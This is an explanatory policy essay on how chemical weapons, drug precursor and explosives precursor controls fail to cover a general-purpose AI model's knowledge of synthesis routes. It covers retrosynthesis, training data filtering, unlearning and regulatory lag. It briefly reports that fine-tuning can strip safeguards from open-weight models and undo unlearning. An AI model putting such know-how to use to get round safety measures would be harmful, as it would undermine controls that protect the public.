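# Why Sector-Specific Regulation Struggles to Control a General-Purpose AI Model's Dual-Use Knowledge: The Case of Chemical Synthesis

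## What do dual-use chemistry and general-purpose models mean here?

Governments control dangerous chemicals mostly by listing them. Once legislators or treaty negotiators list a substance, anyone who wants to make, hold, sell or export it needs a licence, a permitted purpose, an inspected site or some combination of these. A general-purpose AI model, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text rather than chemicals. That text can explain how chemists make one compound from others, including compounds and ingredients that appear on no list. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves legitimate work but someone could also use it to cause harm. Rules written to control substances do not clearly cover such explanations.

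### Precursors, routes and planning backwards

A precursor is a chemical used as an ingredient in making another. A synthesis route is the sequence of reactions that turns starting materials into the substance the chemist wants, called the target. For example, in *The preparation of aspirin*, a set of teacher notes from the Royal Society of Chemistry, pupils combine salicylic acid with ethanoic anhydride to make aspirin, then separate it from several other compounds in the mixture. The two ingredients are the precursors, and the route has one step.

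BHASVIC's *Chemistry Society* (2025) describes a longer route to aspirin, which students at an English sixth-form college followed over four weeks. They first made salicylic acid from another compound, then turned it into aspirin, purified the aspirin and measured its purity. Salicylic acid was a product in the first week and a precursor in the second. "Precursor" therefore describes a chemical's role in a particular route, and a great many ordinary laboratory chemicals play that role in some route.

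Chemists usually plan a synthesis route backwards. When the American chemist Elias Corey began his career in the 1950s, making a complicated organic compound relied largely on trial and error, according to *Speed read* (2009), a short history on the Nobel Prize website. Corey started from the structure of the finished molecule, chose a bond to break on paper, and then broke up the fragments in turn until every remaining piece was a known compound that chemists had available. He named the method retrosynthetic analysis, and his work on synthesis won him the 1990 chemistry prize. Programmers later built his rules into software that looks for the simplest route.

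The exercise is short for aspirin, because breaking one bond gives salicylic acid. If the stockroom has salicylic acid, the planning is finished. Otherwise, the chemist breaks another bond to work out what salicylic acid can be made from, which is where the college students began. The stopping point depends on which chemicals the chemist can get, and controls on precursors change that.

Most targets have more than one route. *The logic of chemical synthesis*, another Nobel Prize page, describes the difficulty as finding the simplest of many. For aspirin, the German patent office (DPMA) lists three methods that came before Felix Hoffmann's work at Bayer in 1897. Charles Gerhardt made an impure version in 1853, Hugo von Gilm made another in 1859, and Karl Kraut improved on their procedures in 1869. In his US patent, *Acetyl salicylic acid* (1900), Hoffmann contrasted his process with Kraut's,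 which also started from salicylic acid but used a different second ingredient, and insisted that Kraut's product was not aspirin. According to the chemistry reference site ChemThes, both ingredients produce aspirin, though Hoffmann's works better.

The number of options grows quickly as more types of reaction are allowed. Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues (2025), in *General purpose models for the chemical sciences*, cite a calculation in which one type of reaction and a few hundred building blocks give tens of thousands of possible solutions, and five types of reaction give roughly 10²². That is the size of the whole space a planning program would have to search. Far fewer routes to any one compound are workable, but nobody should expect to list them all in advance.

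### How a language model comes to contain chemistry

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks across many fields. Alampara and colleagues contrast such models with domain-specific ones, such as programs that mainly estimate the forces between atoms. A legislator could plausibly treat a program that only plans syntheses as a piece of chemical equipment. A general-purpose model is harder to classify that way because the same model that explains aspirin also drafts tenancy agreements and corrects French homework.

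A general-purpose model learns chemistry from its training data, without anyone programming it in. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment commissioned by governments, describes how developers build these models in stages. Developers first collect and clean an immense quantity of material from across the internet. In pre-training, they feed it to a neural network, a web of simple calculating units whose connections each have an adjustable strength, or weight. A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text, and when a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. After billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, the weights encode many regularities in the text. These include regularities of chemistry, because predicting the next line of a worked chemistry problem is hard without them. Further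 training, called post-training, then shapes how the model answers people.

The text from which a model learns chemistry is mostly ordinary. *ChemPile* (Mirza, Alampara and colleagues, 2025) is an open collection of chemical training data with more than 75 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). It includes open textbooks, university lecture notes, transcripts of YouTube courses, US Olympiad problems from 2003 to 2024, millions of research papers and abstracts, and safety data sheets, which describe for workers how a chemical affects the skin and lungs. A company training a commercial model will use its own mix of data and may not disclose it, but textbooks, papers and safety data sheets are widely available online.

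One fact from this material can be useful in several trades. *Manufacture of Aspirin*, Hird's revision note for A-level students, explains that the reaction pupils run in the aspirin lesson is also the industrial one. In the Royal Society of Chemistry notes, pupils add a solution of an iron salt to their crude product, and a purple tinge means that some salicylic acid remains. A drug maker has to watch for the same impurity. Toxicologists have used the same colour change as a quick urine test after a suspected aspirin overdose, since the body turns aspirin back into salicylate. Quite different laws govern the classroom, the factory and the poisons unit, even though the chemistry is identical in all three.

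Training text therefore arrives without legal labels, so developers who want to exclude a subject have to search for it in modern training sets, which hold at least hundreds of millions of documents. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes an attempt to exclude knowledge related to biological threats. The researchers checked every document against a blocklist of terms and passed those with two or more matches to a trained classifier. This kind of filtering is imprecise. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when this classifier caught 98% of the target material, only 44% of what it flagged belonged there, and the filter removed over 8% of the training data.

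Hazardous and benign knowledge also overlap inside the model. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, name chemical synthesis, alongside virology and biosecurity, as a field where the two share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. They measured the overlap for biology by giving a model with 14 billion parameters (its weights and other adjustable numbers) questions from a hazardous biology test and an ordinary virology exam, and recording the network's internal state just before each answer. Of the ordinary virology questions, 43% fell inside the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones. The measurement reduces 5,120 dimensions to two, which can make groups look closer than they are, and it covers virology rather than chemistry. However, Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, describes the same overlap in industrial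 chemistry, where benign and hazardous tasks share much of their representation in the network's early and middle layers.

Developers can separate a model's knowledge of one subject from the rest if they choose the boundary before training starts. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on English Wikipedia and steered what it learned from biology articles into a reserved set of weights, which they then set to zero. Compared with leaving the biology articles out of training, this gave a better trade-off between removing biology knowledge and keeping everything else. The method slowed training by 6%.

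The boundaries of their category were unclear, though. In one comparison they removed only the biology articles; in a stricter one they also removed medicine, chemistry and environment. The model trained with the stricter filter needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn the subject, against 85 million for the other. This modest gap suggests that articles on the neighbouring subjects contained some biology. Biology is at least an established subject. "Everything that leads to a chemical on this schedule" is a legal category that cuts across organic chemistry, pharmacology and industrial practice, and a developer would have a much harder time sorting documents by it.

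### Knowledge, materials, equipment and skill

Making a chemical, harmful or not, takes materials, equipment and skill as well as knowledge. In the school aspirin lesson, the knowledge fits on a worksheet and the materials are a few bottles from the prep room. The equipment is a flask, a water bath, a filter and a fume cupboard, and the skill comes mostly from the teacher.

The Royal Society of Chemistry notes give examples of that skill. One reagent spoils if moisture gets into it, which has made the experiment fail for some teachers, so the notes suggest checking it first. If no crystals appear, they suggest scratching the inside of the beaker with a glass rod. After filtering, much of the measured weight may be water. Every laboratory has practical knowledge like this, and most of it is never written down. Alampara and colleagues use the usual term, tacit knowledge, for what people cannot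 readily put into words, including troubleshooting and a sense of what is about to go wrong. They also point to variables that chemists rarely control and mention to one another only in private, if at all, such as seasonal changes in the laboratory's air. Mirza and colleagues liken their training collection to a chemist's education, in which laboratory work supplies the hands-on skill, but the collection contains textbooks, papers and problems and nothing equivalent to laboratory work.

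Some practical skill can become written knowledge, however. Once a teacher has written down the trick with the glass rod, that text can end up in a training set. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge and can coach a user through video and audio in real time. They cite a test in which o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. The result is striking, and newer models are stronger, but the test concerned virology, and giving advice on a failed procedure is different from having the manual skill to carry it out.

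A language model supplies part of what a person would need to make a weapon: knowledge, and whatever part of the skill people have managed to write down. According to Bengio and colleagues, some experts hold that acquiring equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures remain significant obstacles for a novice. Chemical law applies mainly to materials, and to some extent to equipment and sites. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much a model adds to a person's ability compared with a stated baseline, such as internet search. They need experiments to measure uplift, because they cannot determine it by looking at what a model contains.

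### Sector rules, horizontal rules and where the model runs

Sector-specific regulation is written for one industry or class of goods, such as chemicals, medicines or aircraft. The officials who enforce chemical rules know chemistry and have powers over plants, traders and licence holders. Horizontal regulation applies to a technology in whatever field people use it, and the European Union's AI Act is a prominent example. Its enforcers have powers over the companies that develop models, but chemistry is only one of the hundreds of fields in which people use those models. A model's answer about a synthesis route concerns chemistry but comes from software, so each set of officials has a reason to treat it as the other's responsibility.

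What either of them could do about it depends on where the model runs. With a hosted model, the company keeps the weights on its own computers, and people reach the model through a website or a programming interface. They use a whole system, not just the model. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, the system around it, which has a chat window, web access and content processing. Such a system can also include safeguards, the measures that stop or limit harmful use: trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and account checks. The company can tighten these for all its users at once, and it can close an account.

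An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. When someone runs it on a private machine, the developer can't filter their queries or close their account. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data they choose, and Bengio and colleagues warn that users can strip many safeguards from open-weight models. Developers could instead remove the knowledge before release, but the removal has to last. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) point out in *DETER* that fine-tuning can rapidly undo unlearning, in which developers train a finished model to lose its knowledge of a subject. They find more promise in intervening during pre-training, before the model has learned the subject.

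A regulator who finds a fault in a hosted model can order the company to fix it, and the fix reaches everyone who uses the model. If the fault is in weights that people have already downloaded, the company can publish a corrected version, but it cannot recall the old copies.

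## What do chemical controls regulate?

Five instruments contain most of the controls on chemicals for weapons, drugs and explosives. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997 with 193 member states, bans chemical weapons entirely. The United Nations (1988) convention against drug trafficking lists drug precursors in two tables. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) limits public access to chemicals that have been used in homemade explosives. The Australia Group is an informal group of exporting countries that keep common control lists. In the United States, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) set security rules for sites with dangerous stocks until Congress let the programme expire in 2023.

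| Instrument | What triggers control | Who bears the duty | Does it cover information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | For the ban: the purpose for which someone has any toxic chemical or precursor. For declarations and routine inspections: a named chemical or family, usually with a quantity, or a plant's output of unlisted organic chemicals | States, which impose duties on companies and individuals through national law | Not in the definition of a weapon. A separate ban on assisting anyone "in any way" could extend to it |
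| 1988 UN drug convention | A name in Table I or Table II. Criminal offences also depend on knowing about the illicit use | States, then manufacturers and traders under national law | Not in the tables. The convention's offences include counselling a drug crime |
| European Union Regulation 2019/1148 | A name, and for the public ban a concentration. Sales to businesses also depend on the customer's purpose | Sellers, online marketplaces, professional users and the public | Only warnings along the supply chain, sales records and reports of suspicious deals |
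| Australia Group lists | A named precursor, or equipment that meets a specification. For unlisted goods, a suspected weapons use | Exporters, under licences from their own governments | Partly: technology tied to listed items, but not information in the public domain |
| CFATS (lapsed 28 July 2023) | A named chemical at a site, with its quantity and concentration, followed by an assessment of the site's risk | Owners and operators of high-risk sites | Only information about a site's security weaknesses |

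### The general purpose criterion

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article II defines chemical weapons to include toxic chemicals and their precursors, unless they are intended for purposes the Convention does not prohibit and their types and quantities fit those purposes. The definition also covers munitions and devices specifically designed to cause harm with such chemicals, and equipment specifically designed for use directly with those munitions and devices, so it excludes ordinary laboratory glassware.

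Lawyers call the rule on chemicals the general purpose criterion, and it reaches so far because its terms are broad. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its action on life processes, whatever its origin. A precursor is any reactant that takes part at any stage in producing a toxic chemical, by whatever method. Read literally, these definitions make aspirin a toxic chemical, because an overdose can kill, and salicylic acid its precursor. A school lesson on making aspirin is lawful because its purpose is peaceful and a few grams is a sensible amount for a lesson.

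Article II lists the permitted purposes, which include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against toxic chemicals. Armed forces may use chemicals in ways that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare, and police may use them for law enforcement, including riot control. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* points out that the treaty has no matching list of forbidden purposes. The ban covers every purpose that is not permitted, so the negotiators did not have to predict every future weapon.

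The condition on types and quantities lets inspectors and courts examine more than a person's stated intention. Suppose a dye company uses twenty drums a year of compound A, a poisonous chemical that isn't on any schedule. Twenty drums in its warehouse would fit its business, but two hundred would need an explanation. So would a single drum in the garage of a man who has never worked with dye. If he intends to poison people with it, the compound is a chemical weapon, and so is any ingredient he has bought to make more.

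According to the OPCW, any chemical intended for chemical weapons purposes is a chemical weapon, even if it does not appear on the Convention's schedules, though people sometimes claim that unlisted toxic agents are lawful. The treaty's Annex on Chemicals, in a copy hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, also states that its lists "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

The Novichok nerve agent used in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was already a chemical weapon, although Novichok agents were not on any schedule until member states added them in November 2019. Chlorine is still not on any schedule, and waterworks across the world depend on it, but OPCW investigators have treated its use against people in Syria as the use of a chemical weapon.

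The treaty binds states, and Article VII requires each of them to pass criminal laws against the same conduct by people on its territory. Courts can read those laws more narrowly than the treaty's wording suggests. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a woman had used toxic chemicals against a romantic rival and caused a minor burn. The American statute closely followed the treaty's definition, but the US Supreme Court held that Congress had not meant it to cover such a local crime. The statute still covered terrorism and attacks that could cause mass suffering.

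Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention does not mention knowledge. A written synthesis route is not a chemical, a munition, or equipment for use with a munition. The closest provision is Article I, in which states promise never to assist anyone, in any way, in an activity that the Convention prohibits. Whether such wording could cover a model's answers depends on the law of assistance and of technical exports, which developed separately from the chemical lists.

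### Schedules, declarations and inspections

Inspectors cannot tell what a chemical is intended for by looking at it, so the OPCW's routine checks rely on the schedules and on sites that countries have declared. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for a student simulation, summarises the criteria for Schedule 1, which covers chemicals with little or no peaceful purpose that states developed or used mainly as weapons. Schedule 2 includes precursors that take part in the final stage of making certain listed chemicals. The *Annexure on Chemicals* from NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention, lists criteria for Schedule 3 that include past use as a weapon and importance in producing chemicals on the other schedules. Industry may make Schedule 3 chemicals in large commercial quantities.

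A schedule entry can name one compound or define a family. Some entries describe a structure and list the chemical groups that may attach to it, and every combination counts as listed. An entry with two variable positions and ten permitted groups at each would cover up to a hundred compounds, including some that nobody had made. Family entries therefore cover close relatives of known agents, but not compounds with a different core structure.

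Companies report their activities to a national authority, which sends declarations to the OPCW. The rules are strictest for Schedule 1 chemicals. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. A plant site must declare its production of a Schedule 3 chemical if it makes more than 30 tonnes of it in a year.

A Hong Kong Legislative Council paper on the Convention explains that facilities producing unlisted "discrete organic chemicals" must also declare themselves if they exceed specified amounts. The general threshold is 200 tonnes a year, with a lower one for certain classes of compound. Aspirin is a discrete organic chemical, so a large aspirin plant would have to declare. Plants of this kind receive a large share of the OPCW's industrial inspections. Under the treaty's Verification Annex, inspectors check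 that the site's activity matches its declaration and, in particular, that a plant declared for its unlisted products isn't making a chemical listed in Schedule 1.

Member states have other ways to address suspected breaches. According to the Hong Kong Legislative Council paper, a state may have to clarify activities that raise another member's doubts, whether or not it has declared them. A state can also request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it. No state requested one in the Convention's first 25 years. The OPCW also investigates alleged use of chemical weapons, with help from designated laboratories that, according to WFUNA, must keep passing proficiency tests.

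Article II applies the logic of the general purpose criterion to buildings. A chemical weapons production facility can be a plant whose final stage yields either a Schedule 1 chemical or any other chemical that is suited to weapons and has no permitted use above one tonne a year in the country concerned. A state that built a factory for an unlisted agent could therefore still be breaking the treaty, though routine inspectors might never visit the factory if the state had not declared it.

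Small sites are harder to control. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* names terrorist groups and lone individuals among those who might make a chemical weapon, and small purpose-built laboratories or even homes among the places where they might do it. Nobody declares these sites, and the Convention makes each state responsible for ensuring that people within its borders use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes. National police and regulators therefore have to find the sites themselves, and they usually learn of them from a purchase, a theft or a tip.

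### Drug precursors

Article 12 of the 1988 drug convention, reproduced in Agencia Tributaria's *International regulations*, requires governments to take the measures they deem appropriate to prevent "diversion" of the substances in Table I and Table II. Diversion means taking chemicals out of lawful trade to make illicit drugs. In practice, governments license manufacturers and traders, monitor sales and exports, and require records. Table I chemicals are generally more critical to making the drugs than those in Table II, according to Little Pro's *UN Convention on Drug Precursor Chemicals* (2016).

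A government or the International Narcotics Control Board, the expert body that oversees the drug treaties, can propose a substance for international control by sending evidence to the UN Secretary-General. The Board must then find that traffickers use the substance frequently and that the resulting drug manufacture is serious enough to justify international action. It also considers how easily traffickers could switch to an alternative. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 states, then has to approve the listing by a two-thirds majority.

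The Chemical Weapons Convention allows states to list a chemical because of the risk it poses, but the drug convention normally requires a record of abuse, so its tables do not cover new precursors at first. Traffickers exploit this delay with designer precursors, which are unlisted chemicals made to replace controlled ones. The tables have no equivalent of the general purpose criterion. However, the convention separately calls on governments to prevent trade in "materials and equipment" for illicit manufacture, and many countries prosecute people who supply chemicals knowing what the buyer will make.

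### Explosives precursors in the European Union

The European Union's Regulation 2019/1148 controls substances by concentration as well as by name. As adopted, its first annex listed nine substances that members of the public may not acquire, import, possess or use above set concentrations, which range from 3% to 40% by weight. Member states may license people with a legitimate need to exceed the limits for four of these substances, up to a second ceiling, but may not grant licences for the other five. A second annex listed nine more substances that anyone may buy, but sellers must monitor their sales.

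Sellers do most of the work under these controls. Before supplying a restricted precursor to a business, a seller must ask for proof of identity, company details and the intended use, unless it has checked the same customer within the past year and the order is not unusual. The seller must also judge whether the stated use makes sense for that trade. A garden centre, for example, has little reason to order a chemical that only a laboratory would need. The seller must keep the records for 18 months and report any transaction it finds suspicious to a national contact point within 24 hours, even if it refused the sale.

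Online marketplaces have lighter duties because they usually connect buyers with sellers rather than sell the chemicals themselves. They must tell sellers about the rules, help them comply, and have reasonable procedures for detecting and reporting suspicious transactions. The regulation does not require them to monitor everything on their sites, and it does not hold them liable for a suspicious sale that reasonable procedures missed.

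The duty to report applies only to listed substances, because the regulation defines a suspicious transaction as one that concerns them. A shopkeeper uneasy about an order for an unlisted chemical can call the police, but this regulation does not require it. Lawmakers recognised that criminals can switch substances quickly. If a member state has reasonable grounds to believe that people could make explosives from an unlisted substance, it can restrict the substance immediately and notify the European Commission, which has 60 days to decide whether the measure is unjustified.

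The Commission can also add substances to the reporting list without new legislation, using an urgent procedure if risks change suddenly. Adding to the list of substances closed to the public requires legislation. According to Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, an entry on a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, the Commission began work on a revision in July 2024 and consulted on it until June 2025. One option was to extend the rules to other high-risk chemicals that people could misuse in attacks.

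### The Australia Group's export lists

Australia convened the Australia Group in 1985, after UN investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran. Iraq had obtained precursors and equipment through ordinary trade, and exporting countries had different rules on what needed a licence. The group now has 42 member countries plus the European Union, but no treaty or inspectors. Members agree on common lists of controlled items and put them into their own export laws, so an exporter deals only with its own government.

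The lists cover named chemical weapons precursors, as well as equipment such as reactors, pumps and valves that meet stated specifications. When one member refuses a licence, the others are expected to consult it before approving essentially the same sale. Members also apply "catch-all" controls, under which an exporter needs a licence for unlisted goods if the authorities have warned that the goods may be for a weapons programme. These controls have something in common with the general purpose criterion, but they depend on someone knowing about the buyer.

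Of the five instruments, these lists come closest to regulating chemical knowledge itself. Members control "technology" directly associated with chemical weapons agents, listed precursors and listed equipment, including technical assistance and electronic transfers. However, the controls exempt public-domain information and basic scientific research. They also apply when technology leaves a country, so an answer from a model running in the user's own country is not obviously an export.

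### CFATS and its lapse

CFATS regulated sites that held certain chemicals. *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes how the programme worked from 2007. CFATS regulations listed more than 300 "chemicals of interest", and a site that held or planned to hold one of them in a designated quantity had to report to the Department of Homeland Security. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which came to run the programme, used these reports to decide which sites were high-risk. In 2023 it classed about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk.

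A high-risk site had to write a security plan that met 18 performance standards, covering areas such as fencing, access control and cyber security. Inspectors were to visit every two years and could order corrections. The site also had to have its staff and unescorted visitors checked against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot consult themselves. CFATS made it harder to steal from a large stock or attack the site, but it did not cover someone buying small amounts of ordinary chemicals.

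The legal authority for the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards expired on 28 July 2023. Eric Byer, head of a chemical distributors' association that lobbied for renewal, told 3E, a compliance information company, that a renewal bill had strong support in both chambers of Congress but that one senator held it up for unrelated reasons. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told companies in *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* that it could no longer require them to report their chemicals or follow their security plans, and that its compliance inspections had stopped. Other federal rules, including those on drug precursors and on declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, remained in force.

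Four months later, CISA's head of chemical security wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (Murray, 2023) that the agency had been inspecting about 160 sites a month and finding security gaps in more than a third of inspections. It had also been checking about 9,000 names a month. Murray estimated that at least 200 facilities had newly acquired dangerous chemicals since the lapse without the agency's knowledge.

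Murray, who was arguing for the programme's renewal, thought that CISA would probably have identified someone with terrorist ties during those four months. The figures don't easily support this. In its comments to GAO, the department said vetting had identified 13 such people since it began in December 2015, or about one every seven months. Her estimate would be reasonable if identifications became more frequent after CISA extended vetting to all covered sites in 2019, but neither source breaks the total down by year.

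More than three years after CFATS lapsed, GAO still described it as discontinued. Byer's association had worked with Laurel Lee, a member of Congress, to introduce an amendment to a defence bill that would have restored the programme, but CFATS had not come back. CISA's voluntary help for facilities had also shrunk. The agency offers free advice and training through ChemLock, which began as a pilot in 2021, but it has cut most on-site assessments. Staff actively supporting chemical security fell from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 a year later.

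The auditors recommended that CISA find a way for companies to voluntarily have staff checked against the watchlist. The old checks had cost about $500,000 a year. On 24 August 2026 the department declined the recommendation, citing legal, privacy and resource problems. CISA officials called the lack of vetting a significant risk, but they had not assessed how the end of CFATS affected security overall. GAO could not use the programme's old data because CISA no longer kept them in a reliable form. The available figures cover lost inspections and checks but do not measure how much more likely a theft or an attack has become.

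The Department of Homeland Security completed a report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats in April 2024, nine months into the lapse. President Biden had ordered the assessment in an executive order on AI the previous October. The department found that known limitations in American biological and chemical security rules, and in their enforcement, could combine with wider use of AI tools to make dangerous research outcomes more likely, whether intended or not. It did not quantify the added risk. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. According to GAO, legislation for the 2026 budget then provided for moving certain functions of the department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which had led the assessment, to other offices.

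## Why does restricting a substance leave ways to make it?

Banning a substance doesn't stop people from making it if they can still buy the ingredients, so governments also control those ingredients, called precursors. But precursor controls keep people from making a substance only if they cover every practical way of making it. This problem was troubling drug regulators about a decade before anyone could ask a chatbot about chemistry.

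### Every route needs a controlled ingredient

Suppose a banned substance can be made by three routes. One combines A with B, another combines A with C, and the third combines D with E. If a government controls A and enforces the rule perfectly, it closes the first two routes. The third needs both D and E, so it stays open until the government also controls one of them.

Controls on ingredients prevent the production of a target substance only if every workable route to it uses at least one controlled ingredient. Controlling A and D meets this condition, but controlling A, B and C does not, even though that list is longer. The number of substances on a list is therefore a poor guide to how much the list prevents.

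D and E may also be everyday goods with millions of lawful buyers. Licensing each sale would be a heavy burden, and the few buyers with bad intentions would be hard to identify. American lawmakers faced this problem with cold medicines, which some people used to make methamphetamine. A law signed in March 2006 limited how much cold and sinus medicine a customer could buy and made shops keep a register of purchasers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Methamphetamine*. In 2010 Mississippi became the second state to require a prescription for certain cold medicines. In *Are Prescription-only Precursor Control Laws a Prescription to Lower the Social Costs*, Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2014) note critics' objection that the costs to people with colds might offset some of the benefits.

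Industrial chemicals raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025), written to support new rules on drug precursors, puts lawful use of the listed precursors in the EU at 10.6 million tonnes a year. Manufacturers use them in products such as medicines, fertilisers, batteries and dyes. Companies spend an estimated €22.5 million a year checking customers' declarations of intended use.

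The set of routes can also grow. If somebody finds a way to make A from an unlisted chemical F, they can reach the target without buying A. Making A without permission may well be a crime, but no seller will have asked for a licence or noticed an odd order. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) calls a chemical in F's position a "pre-precursor". The glossary of INCB's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment* (2025) also includes "masked" precursors, which are designed to disguise a controlled chemical and are easy to convert back into it.

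Whether a route is workable depends on who is trying it. A person who knows only the route from A and B can't get past a control on A, even if supermarkets sell D and E. Precursor controls therefore rely partly on people not knowing the alternatives, but they don't stop people from learning them.

### The cycle of designer precursors

Drug producers found alternatives called designer precursors, which are close chemical relatives of listed substances and have no known legitimate use outside research. The European Commission dates the first ones to around 2010 and attributes them to the controls on traditional precursors, which have substantial lawful uses.

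The Commission's report describes how producers got around EU controls on one ingredient of amphetamine. The EU has controlled the ingredient since the 1990s, and producers began making it from an unlisted chemical, here called P. The EU listed P in late 2013, and seizures of P dropped sharply. By 2018 producers had moved to another chemical, Q, and they soon added a third, R, because they expected the EU to list Q as well. The EU listed Q and R in 2020. Seizures of both declined, and by then producers were preparing the next set of substitutes.

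The same pattern is visible in the EU's total seizures of key precursors, meaning those that contain the core of the drug molecule. These are the peaks and low points for designer precursors between 2012 and 2023:

| Year | Designer precursors seized (tonnes) | Traditional key precursors seized (tonnes) | Designer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 53.4 | 37.3 | 59% |
| 2015 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 45% |
| 2018 | 70.3 | 10.7 | 87% |
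| 2021 | 16.6 | 7.3 | 70% |
| 2023 | 131.1 | 14.2 | 90% |

The low points in 2015 and 2021 each followed a round of listing, but listing can't explain all of the movement. Seizures had already fallen by almost half between 2018 and 2019, before the EU listed Q and R. The totals also combine precursors for several drugs, and seizures depend on how hard police and customs officers look. The designer share is more informative than the tonnage, because a general change in enforcement would tend to affect both kinds of precursor. That share was above two-thirds in every year from 2016.

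Between November 2023 and November 2024, governments used a system run by the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a United Nations body, to share details of more than 500 incidents involving precursors and equipment. The incidents involved 147 chemicals, of which only 18 were under international control. Some of the other 129 were probably subject to national rules, since INCB knows of about 50 countries that control chemicals outside the UN tables. The 129 were not all designer precursors either, since many chemicals used in drug making also have ordinary uses.

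Regulators have started to list chemicals before producers adopt them. In March 2024 the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted to add 16 designer precursors from two closely related series and two fentanyl precursors. According to the European Commission, nobody had detected most of the designer precursors in illicit use, but every member voted in favour. The additions brought the number of chemicals under international control to 51.

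The EUDA's *Drug supply, production and precursors* (2026), a chapter of the European Union Drugs Agency's annual report, credits international listing with a sharp fall in seizures. They fell from 178 tonnes in 2023 to 64 tonnes in 2024, on a broader measure than the one in the table. But the 16 designer precursors came under international control only on 3 December 2024, so countries did not have to apply the new listing for most of that year. Suppliers may have stopped early because they knew about the vote to list the chemicals, and China had widened its own controls in September. However, 2023 was an exceptional year, and 64 tonnes was still above the ten-year average of about 54. More than half of the 2024 total came from the two chemical families covered by the vote.

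Preliminary figures for 2025 already include new unlisted alternatives, and Spain alone seized two tonnes of them. EUDA planned to assess these substances in 2026. The Commission has proposed rules that would let the EU list whole families of designer precursors.

China, which European authorities often report as a source of precursors, has issued its warnings in the same piecemeal way. Xinhua's *China warns against diversion of two chemicals for narcotics production* (2026) reports that China told companies in September to keep two chemicals out of the drug trade. A notice in May covered eight others, and earlier ones came out in 2019, 2023 and 2025.

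Customs officers have trouble with designer precursors even when they open the right container. According to the European Commission's report, a new chemical often lacks a registry number, a specific customs code and a standard name. Officers carry handheld scanners that identify a sample by comparing its optical spectrum with a stored library, which may not include a new chemical. Smugglers also mislabel the packages and invent company names.

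### Why listing takes so long

A producer can switch chemicals faster than the EU can restrict them. According to the European Commission, adding a single precursor to the EU's list can easily take a year. Officials have to invite public comments and notify trading partners, and then the European Parliament and national governments have two months to object. EUDA carried out its first precursor assessments in 2025, and the resulting controls on nine chemicals began on 18 September 2026.

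The best-known delay concerns chemical weapons. Jogalekar (2025), in *The Sarin shortcut*, gives the often-quoted figure of 27 months between the first use of a Novichok agent and its listing in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. The figure is right if counted from the Salisbury attack on 4 March 2018 to 7 June 2020, when the listing took legal effect according to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). Member states had agreed on the change on 27 November 2019, a little under 21 months after the attack.

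*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) dates the entry into force to 20 June 2020, which conflicts with the OPCW's own text. It is still the most useful account of how the time was spent, partly because Kelle was a policy officer at the OPCW for most of that period.

More than seven months passed before any state made a formal proposal. Guatemala raised the possibility of an amendment at a meeting in April 2018, and Russia and Italy called for action two weeks later. They wanted the OPCW's staff to prepare something, but the treaty requires a member state to make the request. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands did so on 16 October.

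Negotiation took another thirteen months. Russia, which denied Britain's accusation that it was involved in the attack, submitted a rival package of additions in November 2018. The OPCW's Executive Council approved the three countries' proposal in January 2019 and rejected Russia's in February. Members had 90 days to object to each decision. Russia objected to the approval and Burundi to the rejection, so both proposals went to the full conference of member states, which adopted both in November 2019 after Russia's had been modified.

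Nearly all of the remaining six months was a waiting period. According to Costanzi Research, a chemistry research group's website, the change took effect 180 days after the OPCW formally notified governments. The 2024 additions to the drug precursor tables also took effect after a 180-day wait, so faster negotiations alone would not remove the delay.

Claims about Novichok agents had been in print long before the Salisbury attack, so counting from the attack also leaves out those earlier years. The OPCW's scientific advisers considered them in 2011, but Kelle reports that the published structures contradicted one another and that nobody had data to confirm which, if any, were real. The schedules stayed as they had been since the treaty came into force in 1997. The advisers recommended considering a change only after laboratories had analysed samples from an actual poisoning.

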